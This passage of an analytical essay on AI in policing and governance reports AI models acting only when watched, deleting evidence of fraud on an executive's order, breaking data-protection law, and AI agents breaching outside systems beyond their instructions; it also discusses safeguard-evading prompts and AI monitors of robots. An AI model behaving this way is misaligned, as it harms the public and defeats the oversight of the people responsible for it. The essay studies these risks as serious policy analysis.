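Katalina Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which have legal duties without being legal persons, as models for imposing duties on AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably follow any set of constraints. Hernandez Delgado's main criticism, a technical one, is that they give no reason to think the law would be easier to instil than values.

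A system might also learn to obey the law only while someone is testing it, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". In experiments, some models have recognised tests and behaved better during them. This is especially worrying for police robots, because the order that matters most may come once in thirty years, and no city can test it under real conditions. Testers can simulate a coup, but a capable model may notice that it isn't real.

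Hernandez Delgado also objects that a machine can follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. To follow the law's spirit, it would need the moral and social judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid relying on. Laws also lag behind social change, and one country's laws conflict with another's. These points are fair, but they matter most in borderline cases. A robot would not need a subtle understanding of what a law is for to see that soldiers may not drag lawmakers out of a vote. However, a ruler could try to make a clear case look borderline, for example by describing the lawmakers as armed rebels, so the robot would also have to judge facts well.

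Hernandez Delgado recommends tests to catch systems that obey only when watched, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a system sees itself, and continued monitoring after deployment. The paper does not conclude that developers should abandon machine police.

### Tests of whether models refuse

The closest evidence on whether machines would refuse illegal orders comes from tests of language models in fictional situations. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor employees' messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the company's profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and that the chief executive had then hurt him. The chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026 and classified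 all the answers by hand.

The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, or 66 per cent. In 85 of those 105 runs, the model reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence before it complied, so few of the deletions came from a failure to understand the situation. The models refused or did nothing in 39 runs and tried to get help for the employee in 16. Four models never deleted anything.

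Seven of the 16 models deleted the messages in all ten runs, and four never did. Two others deleted them in five of the ten. For the example of the 1,000 robots, this suggests that copies of one model often act alike, but not always, and that a police force's choice of model could matter more than anything its officers said to the robots afterwards.

Rivasseau did not tell the models to obey the law, so a supporter of law-following AI could say that the test left out the most important instruction. Aithos Foundation's *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes a test that included that instruction. The foundation's platform, LARA, places models in simulated businesses where they can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each scenario contains an instruction that the model can carry out only by breaking European data protection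 or AI law. A panel of AI judges then decides whether the model broke the law.

Without any instructions about the law, the models stayed within it in 31 per cent of runs on average. Aithos then told them which country's law applied, instructed them to follow it, and gave them its text and examples of violations. Average compliance rose to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent. Models also broke their own makers' usage policies, at rates from 2 per cent for the most compliant to 79 per cent for the least. These two rates are less certain because the policies are vague and no lawyer checked the AI judges' scores for Aithos. Many of the policies also restrict what customers may do without covering how the model will behave.

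A commenter objected that the scenarios give the model contradictory instructions, since the business tells it both to obey the law and to do something illegal. The title is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the models broke the law unprompted. But a police robot given an illegal order would be in the same position, with general instructions to respect the law and a commander telling it to break the law. The large gap between models suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but a force that refused illegal orders only 44 per cent of the time would be a poor safeguard.

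A ruler may also want AI's help long before sending robots into the street. In South Korea, the people who planned the arrests first had to locate their targets. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily OpenAI's chatbot would help with surveillance, including monitoring activists and journalists. Between March and May 2026, the chatbot gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and helped with 40 of 55 requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards.

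Some surveillance is legal, and the technology behind many of the requests also has harmless uses, so helping with one is not the same as obeying an illegal order. Hussain chose requests to explore the range of possible answers, so the 60 per cent does not estimate how often the chatbot would help with surveillance in general. One person coded the answers, and the website did not show which version of the model produced them. Even so, the study shows that an official who once needed help from reluctant colleagues may now be able to get it from a public website.

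None of these experiments put a model in control of a robot or gave it police powers. Some of the models may have recognised that the situations were invented, which could have made them more careful than they would be in reality, or less careful because nobody would get hurt. Businesses and police forces can add safeguards that the tests left out, such as a second system that checks each action. But a real commander would probably make an illegal order sound more innocent than Rivasseau's chief executive did. The tests are therefore good reason not to assume that current models would refuse an illegal order, but they don't measure how often a police robot would obey one.

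### Harm that nobody in charge ordered

Police robots could also harm the public if someone hijacked them. Robots that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attacker who found one flaw might gain control of many robots at once. Bribing or threatening 1,000 officers would take far longer, and somebody would probably report it. Forethought notes that an attacker could disable some machines and seize the rest. A central platform, like the one Hangzhou's police use to dispatch their robots, would be an obvious target. With law-following AI, the robots could refuse an attacker's false orders, but this would not help if the attacker could replace the AI software itself.

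AI agents have also exceeded their instructions without anyone hijacking them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable. A police robot or AI official with access to medical, tax and location records could do similar damage while searching for a suspect, even if its orders were lawful.

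In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

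A duty to obey the law might not have prevented this, because a system that thinks it is in a simulation may not believe it is breaking any real law. A police robot that mistook a real raid for a training exercise could injure people for the same reason. A ruler could cause the mistake deliberately by telling the robots that the people outside parliament were actors. Human officers can fall for the same lie, but some of 1,000 officers would probably notice that the people in front of them were really afraid, whereas 1,000 robots running one model might all miss it.

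## Whether human override works

Governments usually require that a person be able to overrule a machine in case it makes a mistake or obeys a bad order. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping "a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Human override means that a person can stop, correct or reverse a machine's action in time to matter, which is easy to require by law but much harder to provide.

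### What an override needs

Suppose a patrol robot wrongly identifies a man on a bench as a wanted burglar and moves to block his way. The officer supervising it has to notice and then understand that the match is wrong, which is difficult if her screen shows only a name and a score. She needs enough time to act before the man gets hurt, and the authority to stop the robot without asking a sergeant. The police also must not penalize her for stopping it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about targets for the number of cases handled. If the police rank officers by how many alerts they clear in an hour, careful checks will hurt her ranking.

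The override fails if any one of these conditions is missing, so a stop button proves little by itself.

Whether override works also depends on when the person steps in. If an officer is looking at another screen, a robot that needs her approval before acting will wait, but one that she only supervises will carry on, even if it is making a mistake. Reversing an action afterwards doesn't require quick reactions. It works well for a fine, which a court can refund, but only partly for a night in a cell and not at all for a fatal shot.

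One machine can combine these arrangements. The Hangzhou traffic robots give reminders under supervision, but any penalty needs an officer's approval first.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to write several of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some police uses of AI. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Another article requires organisations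 that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many robots one officer may supervise or how much time she must have for each decision. It requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could set such limits on that basis, but a police force could also claim to comply without them. An officer who knows about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can still be subject to it.

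A stricter rule applies to systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, where a false match can do the most harm, and for migration, border control and asylum, if they consider it disproportionate. The second check may also not be fully independent, because a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

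These rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments published that July postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amending law, on EUR-Lex, gives older systems longer. If police start using a high-risk system in November 2027 and don't change its design significantly, they have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

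Many patrol robots may never come under Article 14. The examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* exclude software that detects helmetless riders, weapons or unusual behaviour. They also exclude robots and drones that assess a crime scene for armed people or hazards, unless the system has biometric functions. On that reading, the main functions of Hangzhou's robots would fall outside the rule, and so would Shenzhen's detection of abnormal behaviour. The Commission's final guidelines on the high-risk category are due by August 2027, so some of these exclusions could still change. The exclusions make sense for a robot that only gives reminders, but software that detects "a fighting stance" could lead officers to use force against someone who was dancing.

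### Evidence that reviewers defer to machines

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green (2021) concluded that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks the policies are worse than useless in some cases, because they give false reassurance about faulty algorithms and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025).

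Experiments support part of this criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer, so expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled.

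Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and better at judging how far to trust the algorithm. The cadets learn about AI and military decisions, but the study can't show that this caused the difference. They had also volunteered, and no lives depended on their answers.

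*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a way to measure deference by counting the cases where a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the machine's wrong one. This is better than counting how often people agree with the machine, because someone who agrees may have reached the same correct conclusion independently.

Evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Judges can also ignore a machine, as in Kentucky, where they adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment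 tool and then drifted back towards their old habits.

An experienced detective checking one important match may therefore be fairly safe from automation bias. But an officer who has to clear hundreds of alerts in a shift works in conditions more like those of the online workers. She may also become less careful as the machine improves, because after 500 correct alerts there seems little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

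People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An override improves safety only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

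### One officer and 20 robots

Suppose one officer supervises 20 patrol robots, and each raises six alerts an hour. If she does nothing else, she has 30 seconds for each of the 120 alerts. That may be enough to check a picture of a rider without a helmet, but it is unlikely to be enough to decide whether two men are fighting or playing.

Alerts can also pile up even when her average time is short enough. Suppose 19 alerts out of 20 take her 15 seconds each, and the other takes five minutes because she has to question someone through the robot's speaker. Her average is 29.25 seconds (0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 300), so on average she can just keep up. But about ten more alerts arrive while she deals with one long case.

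If alerts arrive at random and she takes them in order, queueing theory gives an average wait of λE[S²] ÷ 2(1 − ρ), where λ is the number of alerts per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared handling times, and ρ is the share of her time that the alerts take up. With 20 robots, λ is 1/30, E[S²] is 4,713.75 and ρ is 0.975, so the average wait is about 3,140 seconds, or 52 minutes. This long-run figure assumes that each shift inherits the previous one's backlog. With 10 robots, the wait falls to about 77 seconds.

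After 52 minutes, the officer can usually only try to reverse what a robot has done. She could deal with the most urgent alerts first, but she would then rely on the software to identify them. She could also keep up by approving alerts without really looking at them, and it's possible that nobody would notice until something went wrong.

Police have described similar limits. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026), officers from several American agencies helped design a tool for watching video from many patrol robots. One detective said he could open four videos at once, but "can't fully make sense of each one". The tool uses a language model to pick out incidents such as fights, thefts and falls, so officers don't have to watch everything.

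The researchers tested the software on 20 patrol videos, in which student actors staged incidents on a university campus. The software found 66 per cent of the half-minute segments that contained an incident, and 47 per cent of the segments it flagged contained one. The designers had chosen to accept more false alarms to miss fewer incidents, but the software still missed about a third. An officer who looked only at the alerts could not have corrected those omissions.

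More time per alert would shorten the queue, but it might not stop officers from deferring to the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the effect of time pressure on automation bias remains unclear.

### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent dispute about human approval at machine speed comes from war. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. An American unit of twenty people had earlier used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

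Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

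Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but any approval of the school may have taken longer, since many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets before the war. Early accounts of such systems can also be wrong. Kahn and colleagues think initial reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably mistaken in saying that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike.

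The explanations in the press would also point to different failures of override. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer with two hours to study the same records might still have approved the strike, because she would have needed newer information from another source. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, a person noticed the problem but lacked the power to stop the attack. If people trusted the software too much, they may have had both the information and the authority but failed to use them. Only the Pentagon's evidence could show which failure happened, or whether several did.

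Police could make each of these mistakes on a smaller scale. For example, an old address in a database could send a robot to the wrong flat, and an officer who checked the robot's route against the same database would find nothing wrong.

### When officers lose the skill

An officer can have good information and plenty of time but lack the experience to judge what she sees. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh argues that automation will cause police to lose some of their core skills. She compares them to a metalworker who once shaped parts by hand, then became a machine operator and gradually lost the craft.

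For police, the most important skill at risk is recognising suspicious behaviour. American courts trust officers to do this because of their training and experience. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court relied partly on an officer's long experience of detecting thieves when it approved his decision to stop three men outside a shop. Some officers now use software that directs where they patrol and whom they watch. A recruit who learns to wait for alerts may never develop the judgement needed to recognise a bad one.

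Joh doubts that a human in the loop always provides real oversight, because an operator may be unable to perceive everything a complex machine detects, react as fast as it does or recognise its errors. A small force might also keep only a few officers to run its machines, leaving few people who knew how to do the work if the machines failed. Her main concerns, however, are how courts should treat police expertise and how automation would change police forces and their relations with the public.

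In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, but it also removes the practice that would prepare them for those emergencies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that carry out long tasks and repeatedly ask their users for permission. Users tire of the requests and stop reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also lose the skills they need to judge the system's work.

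Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger that arises when developers treat approval as a sign of success. If tired officers approve confident summaries without checking them, and a company trains its next model on those approvals, the model may learn to write more confident summaries rather than make better decisions.

Neither paper measures a loss of skill among police. Joh predicts one, and Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on studies of other kinds of work. Automation could improve some skills if it freed officers from paperwork and they spent the time with the public. Joh considers this but is sceptical, partly because officers get to know people through small tasks that machines would take over, such as helping after a minor traffic accident.

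### Designs that help

An officer could make her judgement more independent by recording her own view of a scene before seeing the robot's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this kind of commitment reduces over-reliance in people. Recording her view first also leaves a record of how often she and the robot disagreed, and which of them was right.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the alerts. If one alert in 50 were planted, the officer with 20 robots would see about 19 of them in an eight-hour shift. If she approved six, her supervisors would know that she was missing roughly a third and could give her a break or retrain her. The robots would have to be unable to act on planted alerts. Forces could also limit the length of shifts, rotate officers between the control room and the street, and require them to practise without AI. Officers shouldn't benefit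 from approving more alerts.

Explanations are less reliable as a remedy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made people's parole decisions fairer. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a robot says "the man has a knife" and shows a clear picture of his hand, the officer can check the claim, whereas a paragraph about his suspicious manner might persuade her without giving her anything to check.

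Zhou and colleagues' tool follows this principle. Each alert comes with a reason, a confidence level and an image, and the officer can open the video at the right moment. Nine public safety professionals tried it on realistic tasks. They reported less manual work, and more confidence when alerts came with explanations, but they worried about false alarms and privacy. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool improved their decisions. The participants also worked with recordings, whereas an officer supervising live robots would have to decide while events were still unfolding.

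Most of these designs take up officers' time. If an officer spends 20 seconds recording her own view of each alert, she has only 10 seconds left to compare it with the robot's. The force would have to give her fewer robots or let them raise fewer alerts, and so lose some of the savings that made the robots attractive. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring officers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. These drawbacks are real but small compared with the harm from a robot that can detain people or use force.

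### Whether AI monitors could fill the gap

If people are too slow and too trusting, another AI system could watch the robots. It could check every alert in under a second without getting tired. Mitchell and colleagues support some automated checks and suggest that "guardian agents" could warn users whose attention is slipping. But they argue that better tools alone wouldn't solve the problem, because tools can't correct an organisation that rewards officers for approving quickly.

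A monitor could still prevent many mistakes, even though it makes the officer's own review less careful. Suppose the robots make 100 wrong decisions in a month and an officer catches half of them, leaving 50. A monitor that catches 90 per cent would leave 10 for her to review. Even if she trusted the monitor so much that she caught only one of those 10, nine mistakes would affect the public instead of 50. This is a strong reason to use the monitor for errors that are easy to put right, such as a wrong parking fine.

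The calculation depends on the monitor catching errors that the robot misses. If both run the same model or use the same outdated database, the monitor may approve the cases where the robot is wrong. Even a different model may not be independent. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that use another program to help find security flaws in software, and reported that they defer unevenly to that program's evidence. AI reviewers may therefore need some of the same protections as human ones, such as reaching their own conclusion before seeing the robot's.

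A monitor could notice a problem and react in time, but someone has to decide whether it may stop a robot against a commander's wishes. If the commander can switch the monitor off, it offers little protection against an illegal order. If nobody can, a faulty monitor could stop every robot in the city during an emergency. For decisions about force, it is safer to let the monitor block an action but never authorise one, and to give each officer few enough robots that she has time to judge each action before approving it.

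## Who answers when a machine does wrong

Suppose a patrol robot in an American city mistakes a man on a bench for a wanted burglar. It orders him to stay and, when he gets up to leave, knocks him over and breaks his wrist. The officer supervising it is also watching 19 other robots and sees the alert ten minutes later.

The man could reasonably want four things. He may want someone to explain why the robot picked him, in enough detail for him to dispute it, and someone to pay for his injury. He may also want the law to punish anyone who behaved badly, and the police to fix whatever caused the mistake so that the robot doesn't injure someone else. People call all of these "accountability", but a victim can get one without the others. For example, a city can pay him without admitting anything, or sack the officer and keep using the same software.

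### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. We normally blame people only for what they could roughly foresee and prevent. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, so the maker answers for defects and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, and then neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

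Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target, and the programmers may have warned that the machine could act unpredictably. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

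Both arguments rely on the machine being unpredictable, but police can often predict how many mistakes a robot will make without knowing which ones. If tests show that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, a chief who lets it detain everyone it flags knows that it will detain innocent people. The chief accepted that risk and can fairly be held responsible for it. A gap in responsibility remains only where careful testing would not have revealed the danger, and it is probably much smaller than Matthias feared.

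### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also wrongly fall on a person who had little control over what the machine did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

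One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. But because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the instruments confused them.

Responsibility is harder to judge in a more recent case. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at fault. She had been streaming a television programme, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. No one else was criminally punished. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators found that its software made no allowance for people who crossed outside a crosswalk.

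The officer with 20 robots could easily become a moral crumple zone. Her name is in the log, and anyone can see that she failed to respond. The people who gave her more alerts than she could check are much less visible. A police force under pressure to find someone responsible may therefore fill the responsibility gap by blaming her.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

A government could prevent both problems by deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Albania's Constitutional Court did this for Diella, the AI minister, when it said officials remain responsible for what they do through software. A city could require its police chief to sign for every robot, the manufacturer to answer for defects, and each officer to answer only for her own decisions.

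Sparrow would object that it is unfair to hold commanders responsible for acts they could not control. This is a good objection to blaming the supervising officer, but it is weaker against blaming the chief, because he can refuse a robot, take away its power to detain people or give the officer fewer robots to watch, and he took the job knowing its terms.

However, signing a form cannot make someone guilty. If the chief tested the robot thoroughly and an unforeseeable fault still injured the man, the city can fairly make the chief explain what happened and pay from the police budget, but it would be wrong to send him to prison.

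### The man on the bench in American law

In *What San Francisco’s Killer Robots Debate Tells Us About Policing*, Lartey (2022) listed how courts will treat police robots among the unanswered questions. Lawyers for the man on the bench would have to argue mainly from cases about human officers, police dogs and databases.

He cannot sue the robot, which is not a legal person and has no money. He could try to sue the officer under Section 1983, a federal law that allows suits against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, but in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) the Supreme Court held that a seizure happens only when the government stops someone by means it applies intentionally, so an accidental collision would not count. Here the robot's software acted to stop him without the officer's knowledge. His lawyers would have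 to argue that the police formed the intention earlier, when they sent out a robot programmed to stop anyone who matched.

He would also have to show that the seizure was unreasonable, and a wrong match does not prove that, because American courts accept reasonable mistakes about identity. The result would depend largely on how often the robot's alerts were right. For the broken wrist, he could rely on *Graham v. Connor*, under which he would not have to prove malice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that judges should also consider the danger of letting AI systems monopolise force.

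The officer is liable only for her own conduct, though. Failing to look at a screen is probably carelessness, which rarely violates the Constitution. Prosecuting her for a federal civil rights crime would be even harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that she acted wilfully.

Even if she did violate his rights, she could claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, a right usually counts as clearly established only if an earlier court had ruled on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier decision had forbidden releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court did not think that decision covered someone who was sitting. Robots will keep creating new situations,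 so officers could win many cases this way. Even an officer who lost would be unlikely to pay. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied 44 large American jurisdictions and found that officers paid 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in police civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011. Their employers paid nearly all the rest.

The city has no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Cities often reply that an officer departed from policy, but that would be less convincing for a robot, which follows its settings. If police leaders approved a rule that a face match was enough to detain someone, the man would have a strong argument that the rule was city policy. If the setting was the manufacturer's default and nobody at the police department had considered it, his case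 would be harder. He could also sue the city for negligence under state law, but states differ in how far they allow this.

The last possible defendant is the manufacturer. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm. If police use a working robot for a bad purpose, such as beating a suspect, the police should be liable. If the robot malfunctions, the manufacturer should usually be liable, unless the police gave it an unsuitable task or put it somewhere a malfunction would be especially dangerous. They give the example of putting the K5, which weighs nearly 400 pounds, on the narrow platforms of the Times Square subway station. If the robot does its task in an unexpected and harmful way, for example by injuring bystanders while catching a robber, both might be liable.

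The case of the man on the bench does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The robot was doing an approved job, and a product that wrongly flags one person in a thousand has arguably not malfunctioned if its manual lists that error rate. The manufacturer could say that the city knew the error rate and chose to let the robot detain people anyway. The man might do better by arguing that the design was unreasonable because the robot should have waited for an officer before touching anyone. Isaacs and colleagues also discuss a proposal to let courts infer a fault from the accident alone, so that the manufacturer would have to produce evidence to rebut the inference. This would help the man because the manufacturer has the data.

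With self-driving cars, more autonomy usually means more liability for the maker and less for the driver. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police might need the opposite rule, with their liability increasing as their robots become more autonomous. Cars can be better than people at locating objects, but there is no evidence that robots are better at judging whether someone is dangerous, so the law should discourage police from leaving such judgements to them. The liability would have to fall on the department, because holding the supervising officer liable would strengthen the moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a machine's failure that they had little control over.

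Finally, suppose the police found drugs in the man's pocket. Courts sometimes exclude evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally. But in *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers had arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county's database wrongly listed as active, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun they found. The Court reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence. A single false match by a robot would probably not justify exclusion, but it might if police knew the robot made the same mistake every week. Exclusion also doesn't help people who were carrying nothing illegal. In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko argue that neither exclusion nor damages suits are effective remedies against police.

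Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a compensation fund modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers and police departments would pay into it, and victims could claim without proving fault or overcoming qualified immunity. Regulators would base each product's fee on its safety features and past claims, so a robot that kept injuring people would become more expensive to sell.

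### The same case in England

An English court would start from a rule much more favourable to the man. To claim false imprisonment, he need only show that the police detained him, and they must then prove that they had lawful authority. Good faith is no defence. In 2000 the House of Lords upheld £5,000 in damages for Michelle Evans, who was kept in prison 59 days too long, even though the governor had calculated her release date as the courts then required.

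The police would struggle to prove that they had authority to detain the man. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996) that an officer who arrests someone on suspicion must personally have reasonable grounds for that suspicion. A robot is not a constable, and the officer had not seen the alert, so nobody suspected the man of anything when the robot stopped him. Unless Parliament changed the law, the detention would almost certainly be unlawful.

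His claim for false imprisonment would still fail if he could have left by another path. His lawyers would also need to argue that the force itself had detained him, using the robot as its instrument, because chief officers are liable by statute for wrongs that their constables commit, and a robot is not a constable. For the wrist he could also claim negligence. In 2018, in a case where officers making an arrest had knocked over an elderly pedestrian, the Supreme Court confirmed that police owe a duty of care to bystanders whom they injure through their own actions. If police found drugs on him, the judge could, but would not have to, exclude the evidence if using it would make the trial unfair.

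England would therefore probably compensate him more easily than the United States would. It would be no easier to find someone to punish.

### Robodebt

Australia has already had to deal with automated enforcement that wronged people on a huge scale, though it involved no robots or machine learning. From July 2015 to November 2019, its government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach describes how the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

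Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half a year, a total of A$19,500, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the other half. The system would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$750 in each one, including those when she was out of work. If she couldn't explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had her payslips, the government would declare that she owed it money. It could then reduce her future benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account.

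The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its conclusion that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Beach's judgment reproduces its account of how this happened. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that new legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way officials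 assessed income would not change. The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

Many officials had taken part, and it was hard to say who was guilty. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of the 16 people referred to its inquiry had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. It named two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who together committed 25 of the breaches. It could not penalise them because both had left the public service, but for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when they apply for government work. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four offenders who still worked in the public service, but one retired before being penalised.

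The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015, while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the government's ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation would not be admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Andrew Wilkie (2026), a member of parliament, called the findings a rare moment of accountability but said many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

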